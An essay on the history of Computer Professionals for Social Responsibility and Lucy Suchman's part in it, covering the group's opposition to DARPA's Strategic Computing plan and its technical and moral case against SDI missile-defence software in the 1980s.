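# Lucy Suchman and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility: opposition to military computing in the 1980s and its later influence

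## What was Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, and what did Lucy Suchman do there?

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) was a US organisation of computer scientists, programmers and engineers. It began in 1981 as a mailing list at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a Xerox laboratory in California. Its members came together to oppose the use of computers to run nuclear and AI-based weapons, and over the following decade many of them moved on to privacy, working conditions and the design of public networks. The group dissolved in 2013. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist, helped to found CPSR while doing doctoral research at PARC, ran its original chapter with a colleague and sat on its board for most of the 1980s.

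Fear of nuclear war brought the founders together. In *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, a history of the group's first decade, Finn and DuPont (2020) describe a time when Americans still had the Vietnam War in mind, the Cold War seemed to be heating up, and Ronald Reagan's election as president had added to the alarm. People who worked with computers worried in particular about an accidental nuclear war. In a 1982 advertisement for the *San Jose Mercury News*, the group warned that a computer failure, a human error or the two together could start one.

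These people also worked in a field funded largely by the military, with much of the money coming from DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The group mainly opposed two programmes from 1983. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which Reagan announced that March and which was soon nicknamed "Star Wars", was meant to shoot down Soviet missiles automatically. The Strategic Computing Initiative (SCI), which DARPA ran from 1983 to 1993, aimed to develop advanced computing and AI for military use. It relied partly on expert systems, AI programs that apply rules taken from human specialists.

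The group was founded before both programmes. The Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, the notice that announced the organisation's end, says it began in 1981 to question SCI, but SCI did not yet exist. The founders' original concern was nuclear war in general.

### From a mailing list to a non-profit

The list's founders included Severo Ornstein, a hardware designer who had worked early in his career on SAGE, a computerised air-defence system. Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* (2025) dates the start of the discussion to October 1981, on PARC's internal message system. The group soon began meeting in person to discuss what computer professionals could contribute to the movement for nuclear disarmament. Graduate students and researchers from Stanford, people from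 other computer companies and local activists joined in. The group chose its name at a meeting in Palo Alto in the summer of 1982. Early in 1983 it registered as a non-profit, opened offices in Palo Alto and began to publish a newsletter.

Other computer professionals had organised against war before CPSR's founders did. Computer People for Peace was active nationally in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and its members included Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist who later became a leading member of CPSR. In Boston, High Technology Professionals for Peace helped people find jobs outside defence contracting. But CPSR's founders took as their model Physicians for Social Responsibility, which dates from the 1960s and had shown how members of a profession could take a moral position on nuclear war and still speak as professionals. CPSR adopted both that stance and the physicians' structure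 of local chapters.

The group's main work was to be education. The guidelines it published when it registered barred it from introducing or lobbying for specific legislation. The documents Finn and DuPont cite on this point include one that Suchman wrote in 1982. Members read military planning documents, worked out what the plans required computers to do, and explained their findings in talks, articles and the press. Steve Berlin of the Boston chapter toured the country with a slide and audio show about the risks of computers in war. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, circulated a general statement that members had argued over at length in meetings. In it, they declared their alarm at "the increasing role that computers play in the threat of nuclear war".

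Membership carried some professional risk, though less than other kinds of activism in Silicon Valley. Early members told Finn and DuPont that PARC's managers neither supported their activity nor threatened them over it. Nearby chipmakers were firing union organisers in the same years. Still, a major computing conference refused CPSR a booth, and some members lost opportunities in a research field that depended on the Pentagon.

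### An anthropologist among computer scientists

Suchman came to PARC through an interest in large institutions. In *I have, more than ever, a sense of the immovability of these institutions*, an interview recorded at PARC in 1999, Suchman (2000) recalled arriving at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1968 and being preoccupied, like the other students, with what was wrong with major American institutions. Anthropologists at Berkeley were then arguing for "studying up", which meant using their discipline's methods to study powerful organisations at home. Suchman wanted to write a dissertation on everyday life inside a big corporation. A professor sent her to Eleanor Wynn, an anthropologist already at PARC, who hired her to transcribe interviews, and a summer internship followed. Suchman's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a research internship from 1979 to 1984, a doctorate in November 1984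 and a post on the research staff from that year.

Computer scientists in PARC's office research group were modelling office procedures so that machines could take them over, and they assumed that routine clerical work already ran much like a program. Suchman tested this assumption by sitting with the staff of PARC's accounting office while they processed expense reports. She found that the written procedures described what a finished file should look like to an auditor, but not how to produce one, which the clerks had to work out case by case. She concluded that people constantly improvise in order to follow a procedure, not only when they depart from it.

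The doctoral research applied this question to machines. In 1983 Suchman and Austin Henderson filmed people trying to use a new high-speed Xerox copier so that they could compare its instruction screens with what users were actually doing, according to Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*. Suchman did this research in PARC's expert-systems group, where she encountered AI and cognitive science, as she explains in an interview, Gross and Suchman (2021), *Lucy Suchman in Conversation with Ana Gross*. Her dissertation became the book *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), which critiques the assumptions AI researchers and designers of interactive machines made about human action and communication.

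Suchman knew AI from working beside people who built it. She was not a computer scientist, which made her an unusual leader for a group that asked the public to trust its technical expertise.

Finn and DuPont report that computer scientists knew PARC as a place to do research without pressure to apply for DARPA funds. This reputation helps to explain why a group like CPSR could start there. Yet Suchman remembers that PARC "of course also had some government contracts", particularly with DARPA. Fong, in *ARPA Does Windows*, argues more broadly that PARC and other pioneers of the personal computer had ties to a large government-sponsored effort in desktop computing, with DARPA among the sponsors. These accounts are compatible if Xerox paid for most of the research and DARPA for particular projects. Neither Suchman nor Finn and DuPont say how much the contracts were worth, so it is hard to judge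 how far PARC deserved its reputation. PARC's staff also disagreed about the military programmes, and some of its researchers supported SCI.

### Suchman's offices, and what the meetings were for

Suchman was a founding member of the organization. In 1983, while still a research intern without a doctorate, she co-directed its Palo Alto chapter with John Larson. That chapter set the national agenda in the early years.

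Accounts of when Suchman served on the board differ by a year. Her Lancaster University staff page, *Professor Lucy Suchman*, and her curriculum vitae both give 1982 to 1990. Tian Harter's write-up of a lunchtime talk she gave while still at PARC gives 1983 to 1991. The earlier dates are the better choice because they come from Suchman herself, although the two pages probably repeat a single recollection and do not confirm each other. The difference may arise because a board that began in 1982 would have existed before the non-profit did.

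As chapter co-director, Suchman wrote a piece with Larson for the first issue of *The CPSR Newsletter* in 1983 that described the chapter's activities. At local meetings, members could learn "the history and politics of the arms race" and discuss "the underlying morality of technologies designed for global warfare". At public events, the group would "comment specifically on the role that computers play in nuclear weapon systems and strategy". Members could be as political as they liked among themselves, and even argue over what "social responsibility" meant, but in public the group kept to the subject on which they could claim special knowledge. Suchman often led the internal discussions of whether objections to military computing should rest on moral or technical grounds. In 1984 she wrote the group's best-known critique of SCI with Ornstein and Smith.

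In 1990 she was also programme chair of the first conference on participatory design, the practice of working out a new system together with the people who will use it. CPSR hosted the conference and helped to bring participatory design to the United States from Scandinavia.

### Growth, money and the turn to civil liberties

Chapters formed first in cities where computer professionals already had ties to the Palo Alto founders, then across the country. By 1984 the trade magazine *Computing* was calling CPSR the "most interesting and fastest growing" organisation of its kind. Gary Chapman, a former medic with the Army Special Forces, became its first executive director in 1985. Membership peaked in 1988–89 at 3,100 people in twenty-one chapters.

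The loose structure let each chapter follow its own interests, and some members were uneasy about this almost from the start. In 1983 Peter Hubbard of the San Jose chapter complained that the group was drifting away from "the nuclear issue" and asked the newsletter's editors to state its purpose. CPSR took up civil liberties more or less by accident. Chapman recalled that he and Ornstein had wanted more variety in the newsletter in the mid-1980s and were receiving good articles on the subject. In an early civil liberties campaign, CPSR objected to the FBI's planned upgrade of its national crime database on privacy grounds, but also argued, much as it had about weapons, that the system was unreliable and might flag innocent people. The FBI dropped a proposed feature for tracking people's movements, and according to Eric Roberts, a later president of CPSR, it publicly credited the group's 1988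 report.

The end of the Cold War removed much of the urgency that had held the members together. Winograd, as president, asked the 1989 conference what the group should do now. Its leaders disagreed about whether to keep to the risks of unreliable computers, take up several causes at once, or close down. Foundation grants had dried up, and Roberts, then secretary, called 1989 the group's worst fiscal crisis since its founding. Many founding members were doing less or had left. Membership fell to 2,100 by 1991 and to 1,800 by 1995.

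The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a new organisation that campaigned for freedom online, rescued CPSR in 1990. Its founders were the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, the programmer John Gilmore and John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead. With help from the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and an anonymous donor, the EFF gave CPSR $275,000 for work on civil liberties online, the largest single donation in CPSR's history. The money quickly changed CPSR's newsletter. The next issue carried almost nothing on the old subjects and a good deal of material from the EFF, including a long story by Barlow about hackers.

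In February 1991 the leadership held a retreat to discuss the group's direction and asked members for their views beforehand. Several longtime members were unhappy. Jeff Johnson, a board member, wanted to revive the work on reliability and thought it was wrong to assume that world events had ended interest in military computing. Winograd objected that lawyers were now producing most of the civil liberties work, using legal and social arguments on which computer professionals had no special authority. He suggested splitting the organisation in two. Ornstein made much the same complaint about expertise.

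Suchman's contribution was more oblique, at least in the sentence that Finn and DuPont quote. She wrote that she had felt "for a long time" that people used the words "drift" and "development" alternately for the course CPSR had taken. Finn and DuPont read this as concern about changing values, and given the context they may well be right. Read by itself, though, the sentence doesn't show which word she preferred. She observes that the same history looked like a loss of purpose to some members and like growth to others, and "for a long time" suggests that she had noticed the disagreement well before the EFF's money arrived. The sentence is weak evidence of what she thought of the civil liberties work itself, and by her own dates she had already left the board.

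The group kept changing without most of its founders. Its Washington office, under Marc Rotenberg, lobbied officials directly and often successfully, whereas in 1983 the group's role had been educational. In 1994 CPSR helped launch the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which Rotenberg led and which still campaigns on privacy. The money from the EFF had run out by about then. CPSR continued for almost twenty more years with a shrinking membership.

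## Why did Suchman and two colleagues reject the Pentagon's 1983 plan for military AI?

Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman rejected the Strategic Computing plan because they thought it would have computers make critical military decisions that neither machines nor people could make reliably. They published their critique in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984 and, in February 1985, as "The 'Strategic Computing Plan': An Assessment" in *Communications of the ACM*. In the *Bulletin*, as Finn and DuPont quote it, they wrote that "like all computer systems, artificial intelligence systems may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations", and so they argued against using such systems to make decisions "in situations of potentially devastating consequence". The two versions differ in wording, and all other quotations from the critique follow the 1985 text, which the magazine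 *Computers and People* reprinted in its May–June issue.

### What DARPA proposed

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), dated 28 October, describes a programme that would cost about $600 million over its first five years, with $295 million budgeted for the first three. A little over half of the three-year budget would pay for a technology base of chips, new computer architectures, and software for vision, speech, language and reasoning. About a sixth would go to military applications, which DARPA wanted to guide the rest of the programme. Each application had to be demanding enough to "pull" the underlying technology forward.

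DARPA chose three applications. The first was an autonomous land vehicle that could scout up to 50 km across country at up to 60 km an hour, planning its own route, avoiding obstacles and reporting what it found. DARPA estimated that navigation would need an expert system with 6,500 rules that could apply 7,000 rules a second, while existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The plan also mentions weapons delivery as a possible mission for such vehicles and describes future "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that could carry out attacks.

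The pilot's associate would help combat pilots overwhelmed by incoming data by taking over routine chores and spotting early signs of a malfunction. DARPA wrote that it would complement the pilot, not replace him. The third application was a navy battle management system for the commander of an aircraft carrier's battle group. It would estimate the enemy's intentions, propose options, simulate their outcomes and explain how it ranked them. After the commander chose a course of action, the system would prepare and send the orders.

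DARPA wanted AI for these tasks because ordinary programs coped badly with surprises. It gave the example of a radar that was designed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre but had failed in a recent conflict. The other side, which had the same radar, sent in planes in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar kept tracking the middle of the group until it had lost all four planes. Programmers back home needed several days to fix it. DARPA expected expert systems to do better because people could change the systems' rules quickly.

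The extreme case was defence against nuclear missiles, where DARPA wrote that systems would have to react so fast that "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems". In the next sentence it added that the factors affecting these decisions would be very complex and unpredictable.

### More computers for a problem that computers helped to cause

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman began their critique by conceding that AI was "a new and important technology" and that they did not object to the technology base or to "military projects as such". This is milder than the position Roland and Shiman (2002) attribute to CPSR in *Strategic Computing*, a history of the programme. They describe members who warned of "killer robots" and believed that even a chip designer would end up helping to build autonomous killing machines. The article contains no such warnings. Its three authors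 did point out that DARPA meant to direct computer science towards military goals, a subject Suchman returned to decades later when she studied military research funding, but they soon moved on to automated decisions.

Suchman and her colleagues saw three trends in modern war that made one another worse. Weapons were growing more powerful, so a mistake could do more harm. Planners were increasingly distant, in time and space, from the people who carried out their plans, so armies depended on large, indirect systems of command. And war was getting faster, so a miscalculation could spread before anyone could contain it. Technology had produced all three trends and left two nations facing each other with forces that could destroy both in under an hour.

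Suchman and her two colleagues restated DARPA's reasoning as a circular argument. Faster battles require computers, but existing computers can't handle the uncertainty, so commanders must fall back on people. People can't handle the complexity without computers, so the military needs more powerful computers. They found it ironic that the problems came partly from "the very technology that is proposed as a solution".

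This is a fair account of DARPA's argument, though Suchman and her colleagues made it sound more extreme in places. DARPA had written that commanders would keep using computers for routine tasks but would "often" have to rely solely on people when events were unpredictable. The article's quotation leaves out the routine tasks and the word "often". They also claimed that DARPA intended to automate "the control of strategic weapons", but the passage they cite is about defending against such weapons. They do not mention that the pilot and the naval commander would stay in charge.

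The missile-defence passage is their best evidence, because in it DARPA itself expected both near-total automation and great unpredictability. Missile defence was not one of the three applications, but DARPA listed it among the possible uses of the technology developed for naval battle management. The objection is therefore stronger against what the programme might lead to than against the three projects themselves.

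### The moon, the geese and the training tape

As an example of what could go wrong, Suchman and her colleagues described the systems that warned the United States of a missile attack. These were designed to be oversensitive and regularly gave false alarms. Operators dealt with most of the alarms routinely, but several set off the early stages of a full alert. The rising moon caused one, and a flock of geese caused another. A failing chip put random numbers into a message about how many missiles were incoming. An operator mounted a training tape on the wrong drive, and the system treated the simulated attack as real. They cite a 1980 report to the Senate Armed Services Committee on such incidents.

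Each time, people with judgement and common sense had stepped in, and Suchman and her colleagues wrote that "so far" there had always been enough time to do so.

The examples support two points that the article doesn't fully separate: people could recognise an absurd warning because they had information the system lacked, and they had time to check. An automated defence that had to fire within moments would remove that time, however much common sense its designers had built in. The cases show that people and machines together had been safe enough at a slower pace, but not that people are reliable in general, since the operator with the tape had caused the alarm.

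### Directing a friend to your house

DARPA thought the problem of common sense was nearly solved. According to its plan, methods for turning "practical knowledge, common sense, and expert knowledge" into rules had "solidified" and were coming into wide use. As an example, DARPA suggested that someone could create an expert system for local navigation by writing down in detail how a person finds their way through a city with a map and landmarks.

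Like DARPA, Ornstein, Smith and Suchman used an example about finding the way. When you direct a friend to your house, they wrote, you don't explain what to do about fallen trees, accidents or flat tyres. Your friend will manage by drawing on a huge background of experience that neither of you could list beforehand. People rarely notice that they are using it. They concluded that this undermined any attempt to codify common sense, and that expert systems lacked "the common sense of even a small child". Such systems were therefore likely to react strangely to unexpected events, and DARPA itself had identified unpredictability as the great difficulty of war.

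The example is very close to Suchman's research at PARC, where she had found that written procedures leave people to work out for themselves what to do in each case. The resemblance doesn't show that her research was the source, because three people signed the article and nothing in it indicates who wrote which part. Smith could easily have contributed the idea, since according to Finn and DuPont he also wanted CPSR to concentrate on the limits of computing.

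### Promises, and a president who couldn't make a mistake

The article puts much of the blame for DARPA's high expectations on AI researchers, who had made promises they couldn't keep because they wanted funding. In the 1950s many people had expected fully automatic translation soon, and it still didn't exist. When researchers failed to give a machine "reasoning" or "understanding", they tended to redefine the word to fit what they had built, and outsiders took the claims literally.

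Roland and Shiman suggest that DARPA's managers were at least as responsible in this case. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted to strengthen the technology base and was wary of promising particular products. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, insisted on military applications because Congress and the armed services would want a return. Cooper later admitted to using fear of Japanese competition "unabashedly" to win over legislators. Many computer scientists welcomed the money even though they doubted the claims.

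As evidence that the optimism had reached policymakers, the article reproduces a *Los Angeles Times* report of 26 April 1984 on a Senate hearing. Officials were discussing space-based lasers that would hit Soviet missiles just after launch and would have to fire so quickly that a computer might need to make the decision. Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, for president, and asked whether anyone had told President Reagan that he was "out of the decision-making process". George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, replied that he certainly hadn't. Senator Joseph Biden then asked the panel to suppose the president made a mistake. "Why?" Cooper interrupted. "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden answered that Cooper had convinced him that he didn't want Cooper running the program.

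The three authors thought Cooper's remark revealed a belief that computers could take over critical decisions and even correct human judgement. It does sound that way, but the remark is weaker evidence than it looks. The hearing was about SDI, not the Strategic Computing plan, and Cooper may have been defending a policy he didn't believe in. Roland and Shiman, who give Biden's retort in slightly different words, report that Cooper privately opposed SDI and was trying to be "a good soldier". Even if so, he was the head of DARPA, and he told senators that technology might make a president infallible.

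Suchman and her two colleagues end the article by calling the push for "intelligent" weapons a futile search for a technological answer to "a profoundly human political problem". They don't say what a political answer would look like.

### Does AI still lack common sense?

The comparison with a small child applied to "current expert systems" in 1985, and it no longer holds for the best AI. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, can usually give sensible advice about a fallen tree or a flat tyre on the way to a friend's house.

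This doesn't quite refute the argument about codifying common sense. These models got their knowledge of everyday life from training, not from a set of rules that someone wrote down. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman may well have been right that the method DARPA was counting on would fail, but machines acquired a good deal of common sense without it.

Their worry about reliability has held up better. A language model can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when someone rewords it. A warning system would need to be far more consistent, because it runs day and night and must never mistake the moonrise for an attack. An enemy would also be looking for its weak spots.

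### Would better AI make such decisions reliable?

The article also argues that DARPA was hoping for reliable decisions where there might "simply be no way" to achieve them, "with computers or with humans". Fixing the failings of expert systems would not remove this problem. Even a machine with perfect common sense would have only a few minutes of sensor data, and an opponent would be trying to deceive it. It could not practise on real nuclear attacks or undo a mistake.

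Still, the quality of the AI makes some difference even here, because whether time is short depends on how fast the decision-maker can work. An AI that could compare a suspicious signal with every other sensor in a few seconds might have exposed the training tape sooner than people did. But it couldn't produce evidence that doesn't exist yet, such as evidence of what the other side intends. Suchman and her colleagues said only that there "may" be no way to decide reliably, and they didn't prove it. The false alarms they cite show people deciding well when they had time. They give no cases of people failing because they had too little, although DARPA's description of overwhelmed pilots suggests that this can happen.

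If the claim is right, it supports preventing situations in which anyone has to decide so quickly, rather than leaving the decision to a person, who would be unreliable too. This explains why the article ends with politics. DARPA's partial answer was that the new systems would strengthen American defences and so "raise the threshold" for a major war. Computer scientists had no special authority on whether deterrence or restraint makes such a crisis less likely, because that depends on how governments behave.

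### A favourable verdict from the same laboratory

In July 1985 *Communications of the ACM* published *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (Stefik, 1985), a fifteen-page review of the programme by Mark Stefik, who also worked at PARC. His assessment was much more positive. The journal's summary of the article calls the programme "ambitious, flawed by overscheduling perhaps and problems of definition, but basically sound". Finn and DuPont write that supporters like Stefik saw a chance to change computer science research for generations, which was also what CPSR feared.

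The flaws in that summary are about how the research was planned, while Ornstein, Smith and Suchman were mainly concerned with how it would be used. They had accepted the technology base, so a reader could agree with Stefik that the programme was sound and also agree with them that nobody should automate a nuclear decision.

Some of the Pentagon's own advisers also had technical doubts. The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) endorsed DARPA's three applications, but Roland and Shiman recount that two panel members, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, dissented. Brooks had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Everett had played a key role in the SAGE air-defence system, on which Ornstein once worked. Both doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA believed. Brooks thought the plan favoured "the glamorous and speculative"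 over what was feasible, and Everett thought the military needed to understand its problems better before it bought more computing power. Their objections make it harder to dismiss the critique's technical arguments as anti-war politics.

### What the programme had delivered by 1993

DARPA spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing over ten years but did not get the machine intelligence it had promised. It cancelled the autonomous land vehicle, although Carnegie Mellon University continued with a related research vehicle. It also cancelled the pilot's associate, after that project had produced some useful components. The naval battle management project succeeded and gave the navy two expert systems for planning and analysis. DART, a logistics program added later, helped the United States in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman repeat one account that DART was valuable enough to justify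 all of Strategic Computing's spending on AI.

The underlying research had a mixed record too. Speech recognition and language processing met or exceeded their 1983 goals. Expert systems and computer vision, which had looked the most promising, disappointed most. Researchers never managed to combine the abilities of separate expert systems in one general-purpose system, and vision software could not consistently assemble its data into a coherent picture of a scene. Researchers made real advances in computers with many parallel processors, and a service that let university researchers have their chip designs made was a clear success. By the end of the 1980s, DARPA was quietly redirecting the work from machine intelligence towards high-performance computing.

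These results support the warning about inflated promises, but they are weaker evidence for the rest of the critique. Roland and Shiman blame the failure mainly on DARPA's inability to make the parts of the programme work together, not on any inherent difficulty in giving computers common sense. The programme never produced the autonomous weapons that CPSR members feared, so the reliability argument was never tested in combat.

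## Was the group's case against "Star Wars" technical or moral?

CPSR opposed SDI, Reagan's missile-defence programme, for technical reasons, but its conclusion was partly moral. The group argued that nobody could write software for the system that anyone would have good reason to trust. To conclude from this that the United States should not build the system, members also needed a view about which risks a country may take with nuclear weapons. They had been debating since 1982, before SDI existed, how openly to state such views.

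### A program that had to work the first time

In a speech in March 1983, Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Planners had in mind several layers of defence. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), a report by advisers to the programme, describes them for lay readers. A missile is easy to see and fairly easy to destroy while its engines burn, but they burn for only a few minutes. It then releases about ten warheads, perhaps with decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The last chance to stop them comes as they re-enter the atmosphere, and may last 40 seconds. Weapons for the first layer would have to be in orbit, and each could cover only about 2.5 per cent of the Earth's surface at a time.

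The software coordinating all this would have to detect the attack, track thousands of objects, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check which shots had hit. People would have little time to step in, and the complete system would first face a real attack in a nuclear war.

### CPSR's argument and how it spread

In a training packet for its speakers, which Finn and DuPont date to 1987, CPSR called SDI "an armed early warning system". The phrase distinguished SDI from existing warning systems, which had raised false alarms but couldn't fire weapons.

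CPSR argued that SDI's software would be too large and complex for anyone to trust, that nobody could test it under real conditions, and that even if it worked as designed, an enemy might defeat it with a kind of attack the designers had not foreseen. The first reason is the weakest, because some very large programs do become dependable after years of use and repair. The other two are reasons SDI's software could not become dependable that way.

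The packet gave volunteers a transcript of the group's slide show, flyers to advertise it and articles on CPSR's positions. Steve Berlin, who toured with the show, went beyond computing and complained that the administration had developed SDI without consulting Congress or its own advisers on foreign policy and arms control. In 1988 a CPSR study group published a critical report on the National Test Bed, a facility for simulating SDI battles. Jon Jacky, who also wrote for the CPSR newsletter, had explained the software problem to general readers in *The Atlantic* in June 1985. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, he writes that he believes this was the first article in a popular publication to do so.

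### An insider resigns

Later that month David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, resigned from the panel advising SDI's managers on computing. According to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985), he was one of nine scientists the programme had asked to serve at $1,000 a day. The eight short essays he sent with his resignation letter became the fullest statement of the technical case.

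In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In many physical systems, a small change in the input produces a small change in the result, so engineers can test a few cases and trust the ones in between. In software, one unusual combination of events can make a program behave quite differently, and a large program has far too many combinations to test. Programmers therefore work by trial and error and keep fixing mistakes after the program is in use. Parnas had seen debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam, and he knew of programmers who flew by helicopter to navy ships to make repairs. A missile defence would have no time for such repairs during its only battle.

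SDI's programmers would also not know exactly what the program had to do. That depended on the enemy's warheads and decoys, which the enemy could change, and on which parts of the defence survived an attack. Parnas went through the methods that might help and rejected each. He expected little from expert systems, because he doubted that any human specialist could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. Even if he were given the job and all the resources he wanted, he wrote, "I could not do it", and he didn't expect twenty years of research to change that.

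CPSR sold copies of the essays through its newsletter. Parnas was a valuable ally because nobody could attribute his views to pacifism. He had worked for years on software for military aircraft, and he wrote that his conclusions were "not based on political or policy judgments". CPSR's members objected to the growing role of computers in nuclear weapons generally, while Parnas objected to "characteristics peculiar to this particular effort".

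His position changed, though. In one of the 1985 essays, Parnas considered whether it was honest to continue with SDI merely because it might fund good research. He called this an obvious moral issue and said he was no expert on such questions. In an interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, Parnas (1987) said that he wanted no more contracts with the US military and would not work on nuclear weapons for any country, although he still didn't rule out other weapons work. In *SDI*, a chapter subtitled "A Violation of Professional Responsibility", Parnas (1988) described the programme in openly ethical terms. He still held the technical argument, but had come to think that it put an obligation on the people who accepted it.

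### What SDI's defenders answered

In 1985 CPSR sponsored a debate at MIT on whether anyone could meet SDI's computing requirements. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, a well-known critic of AI, argued that nobody could. Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen, who had stayed on the panel that Parnas left, argued the other side. Seitz mainly argued that feasibility depended much more on how engineers divided up the system than on how well they programmed it.

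The panel, which called itself the Eastport Study Group, developed this answer in its report that December. It criticised contractors for designing the weapons first and treating the software as an extra that would cost less than five per cent of the total, and it accepted that there could never be a full-scale test short of war. But it thought the software was feasible if the satellites worked in loosely connected groups and did not all depend on one central picture of the battle. The panel found that tight coordination, for example to stop two weapons firing at the same target, contributed to many of the difficulties and in some cases improved performance by only about 20 per cent. Without tight coordination, engineers could test small parts of the system and infer how the whole would perform.

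The Eastport Study Group compared SDI to America's own nuclear missiles. Planners trust the missiles even though nobody has ever fired them all at once, because one missile's failure doesn't usually cause another's. Anyone who rejects SDI only because it can't be fully tested has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to the missiles.

*"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), a guide to teaching the MIT debate, gives the defenders less credit. Kevin Bowyer, a computer scientist, has Parnas say "We can't test it" and Seitz reply "We can build it", though he admits that this is a simplification. He concludes that Parnas was essentially right and that Seitz did not refute him. This may be fair to Seitz's talk, but the panel's report does explain how testing might work. It is harder to establish whether the parts of the system would fail independently.

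Richard Lipton, another member of the panel, took the idea furthest in a second debate, at Stanford on 19 December. Dave Caulkins of CPSR wrote an admittedly partial account of it for the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985), an electronic newsletter. Lipton proposed satellites that each had their own sensors, weapons and computers, with software from different suppliers, even the KGB. He pointed out that the American banking system worked reasonably well although nobody had ever tested it as a whole. Parnas replied that the satellites would still form a system, because the task was so hard that they would have to share information. He added that nobody had shown that the layers of the defence would fail independently.

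Parnas has the stronger argument here about what an enemy might do. Different suppliers would probably make different programming mistakes, but a new kind of decoy could fool all their satellites at once. Testing each satellite separately wouldn't reveal the problem if nobody had thought of the decoy. The same problem limits the AI pioneer John McCarthy's (1985) argument that simulated battles could put more stress on the software than a real attack. The simulations could contain more missiles, but not a trick their designers hadn't imagined. Others compared SDI to the telephone network, which keeps working when parts of it break. According to the press report *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, Parnas answered that people use the network all the time and that no enemy is trying to make it fail.

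The two sides also disagreed about what SDI was for. Parnas judged it by Reagan's stated goal of making missiles obsolete. The panel didn't expect early versions to be nearly perfect, but thought they would be useful if they left Soviet planners unsure whether an attack would succeed. A defence with that aim can tolerate many failures, so the technical case against it is much weaker. At Stanford, Parnas responded with an argument that may be right but rests on strategy rather than computer science. He said the United States would keep its own missiles because it could not trust the system, while the Soviet Union would have to assume that the system worked and respond accordingly.

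### What became of SDI

The United States never built the system. Finn and DuPont put the programme's cost at $22 billion over eight years, far below contemporary estimates of $400 billion to $800 billion. Work on missile defence continued with the smaller aim of stopping a few warheads from a hostile minor power or an accidental launch. By 2002, according to figures Bowyer quotes, the United States had tried 20 times in about 15 years to hit a target in flight and had succeeded six times. None of these tests was a real attempt to hit targets that used decoys or other countermeasures.

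Bowyer also describes a dispute over software that the contractor TRW had written to distinguish warheads from decoys. A review team concluded that the software worked properly if the Pentagon was right about which warheads and decoys an enemy would use. Parnas had identified this reliance on assumptions about enemy weapons as a weakness in 1985.

Nobody finished SDI's software, so the programme's fate doesn't settle the argument. Some of Reagan's supporters maintain that SDI succeeded anyway, because trying to respond to it helped bring about the Soviet Union's collapse. If they are right, CPSR could have been correct about the software and still have missed part of what SDI achieved.

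### Wrong, or unworkable?

CPSR members debated, in discussions that Suchman often led, whether to say publicly that using computers in this way was wrong, or only that it would not work. Brian Smith strongly favoured technical arguments. Finn and DuPont don't report which side Suchman took. The message of hers that they cite dates from 2 July 1982, eight months before Reagan's speech, so it concerned military computing in general.

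Very little of the record on SDI concerns Suchman. The speakers' packet, the slide show and the 1988 report were the group's work, and Finn and DuPont credit her with none of them. She also didn't speak for the critics at MIT or Stanford. The closest she came to a statement at the time was the critique of Strategic Computing that she signed with Ornstein and Smith, which quotes a Senate hearing on SDI. In an interview with Hendrix (2021), in *AI and National Security*, she mentioned SDI as part of the background to CPSR's founding. She said the group's first concern was the automation of command over nuclear weapons and that its members were arguing "all of the reasons that that was a really bad idea", but she didn't say which reasons were hers.

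Smith's approach had two advantages. Programmers knew more about software than most voters and politicians did, but not more about the ethics of war. Technical arguments also let people with different politics work together. CPSR did not require its members to share an ideology, and it could work with Parnas, who had spent years improving weapons.

But experts have less authority when they disagree in public, as Parnas, Cohen, Seitz and McCarthy did. *Speaking as scientists*, which compared physicists and computer professionals in the Star Wars debate, found that physicists reached some consensus by appealing to laws of nature. Computer professionals never reached the same agreement. Most of their evidence came from experience with earlier projects, and an opponent could always reply that the next project would go better.

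Better technology can also answer a technical objection. Someone who opposes a missile shield only because it will fail has no reason to oppose one that works. Parnas noted in 1985 that the proofs of correctness he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. Programmers have since proved much longer programs correct, so that part of his case is out of date, although his point about unknown specifications is not.

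Technical debate made it easy to set aside the shield's purpose. When critics raised questions of national strategy, Cohen and Seitz (1986), in *Star Wars Software*, replied, "It was not our charter to propose national policy." A moral objection would have put purpose first, and it would still apply to a system that worked perfectly. But with a moral objection, CPSR would probably have lost allies such as Parnas, and officials would have had an easy reason to dismiss the group as one more peace organisation.

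In practice, CPSR never fully separated its technical and moral arguments. The general statement that Smith himself circulated in 1982 deplored weapons that "contribute less to our security than to our common peril", a claim that software testing could not establish.

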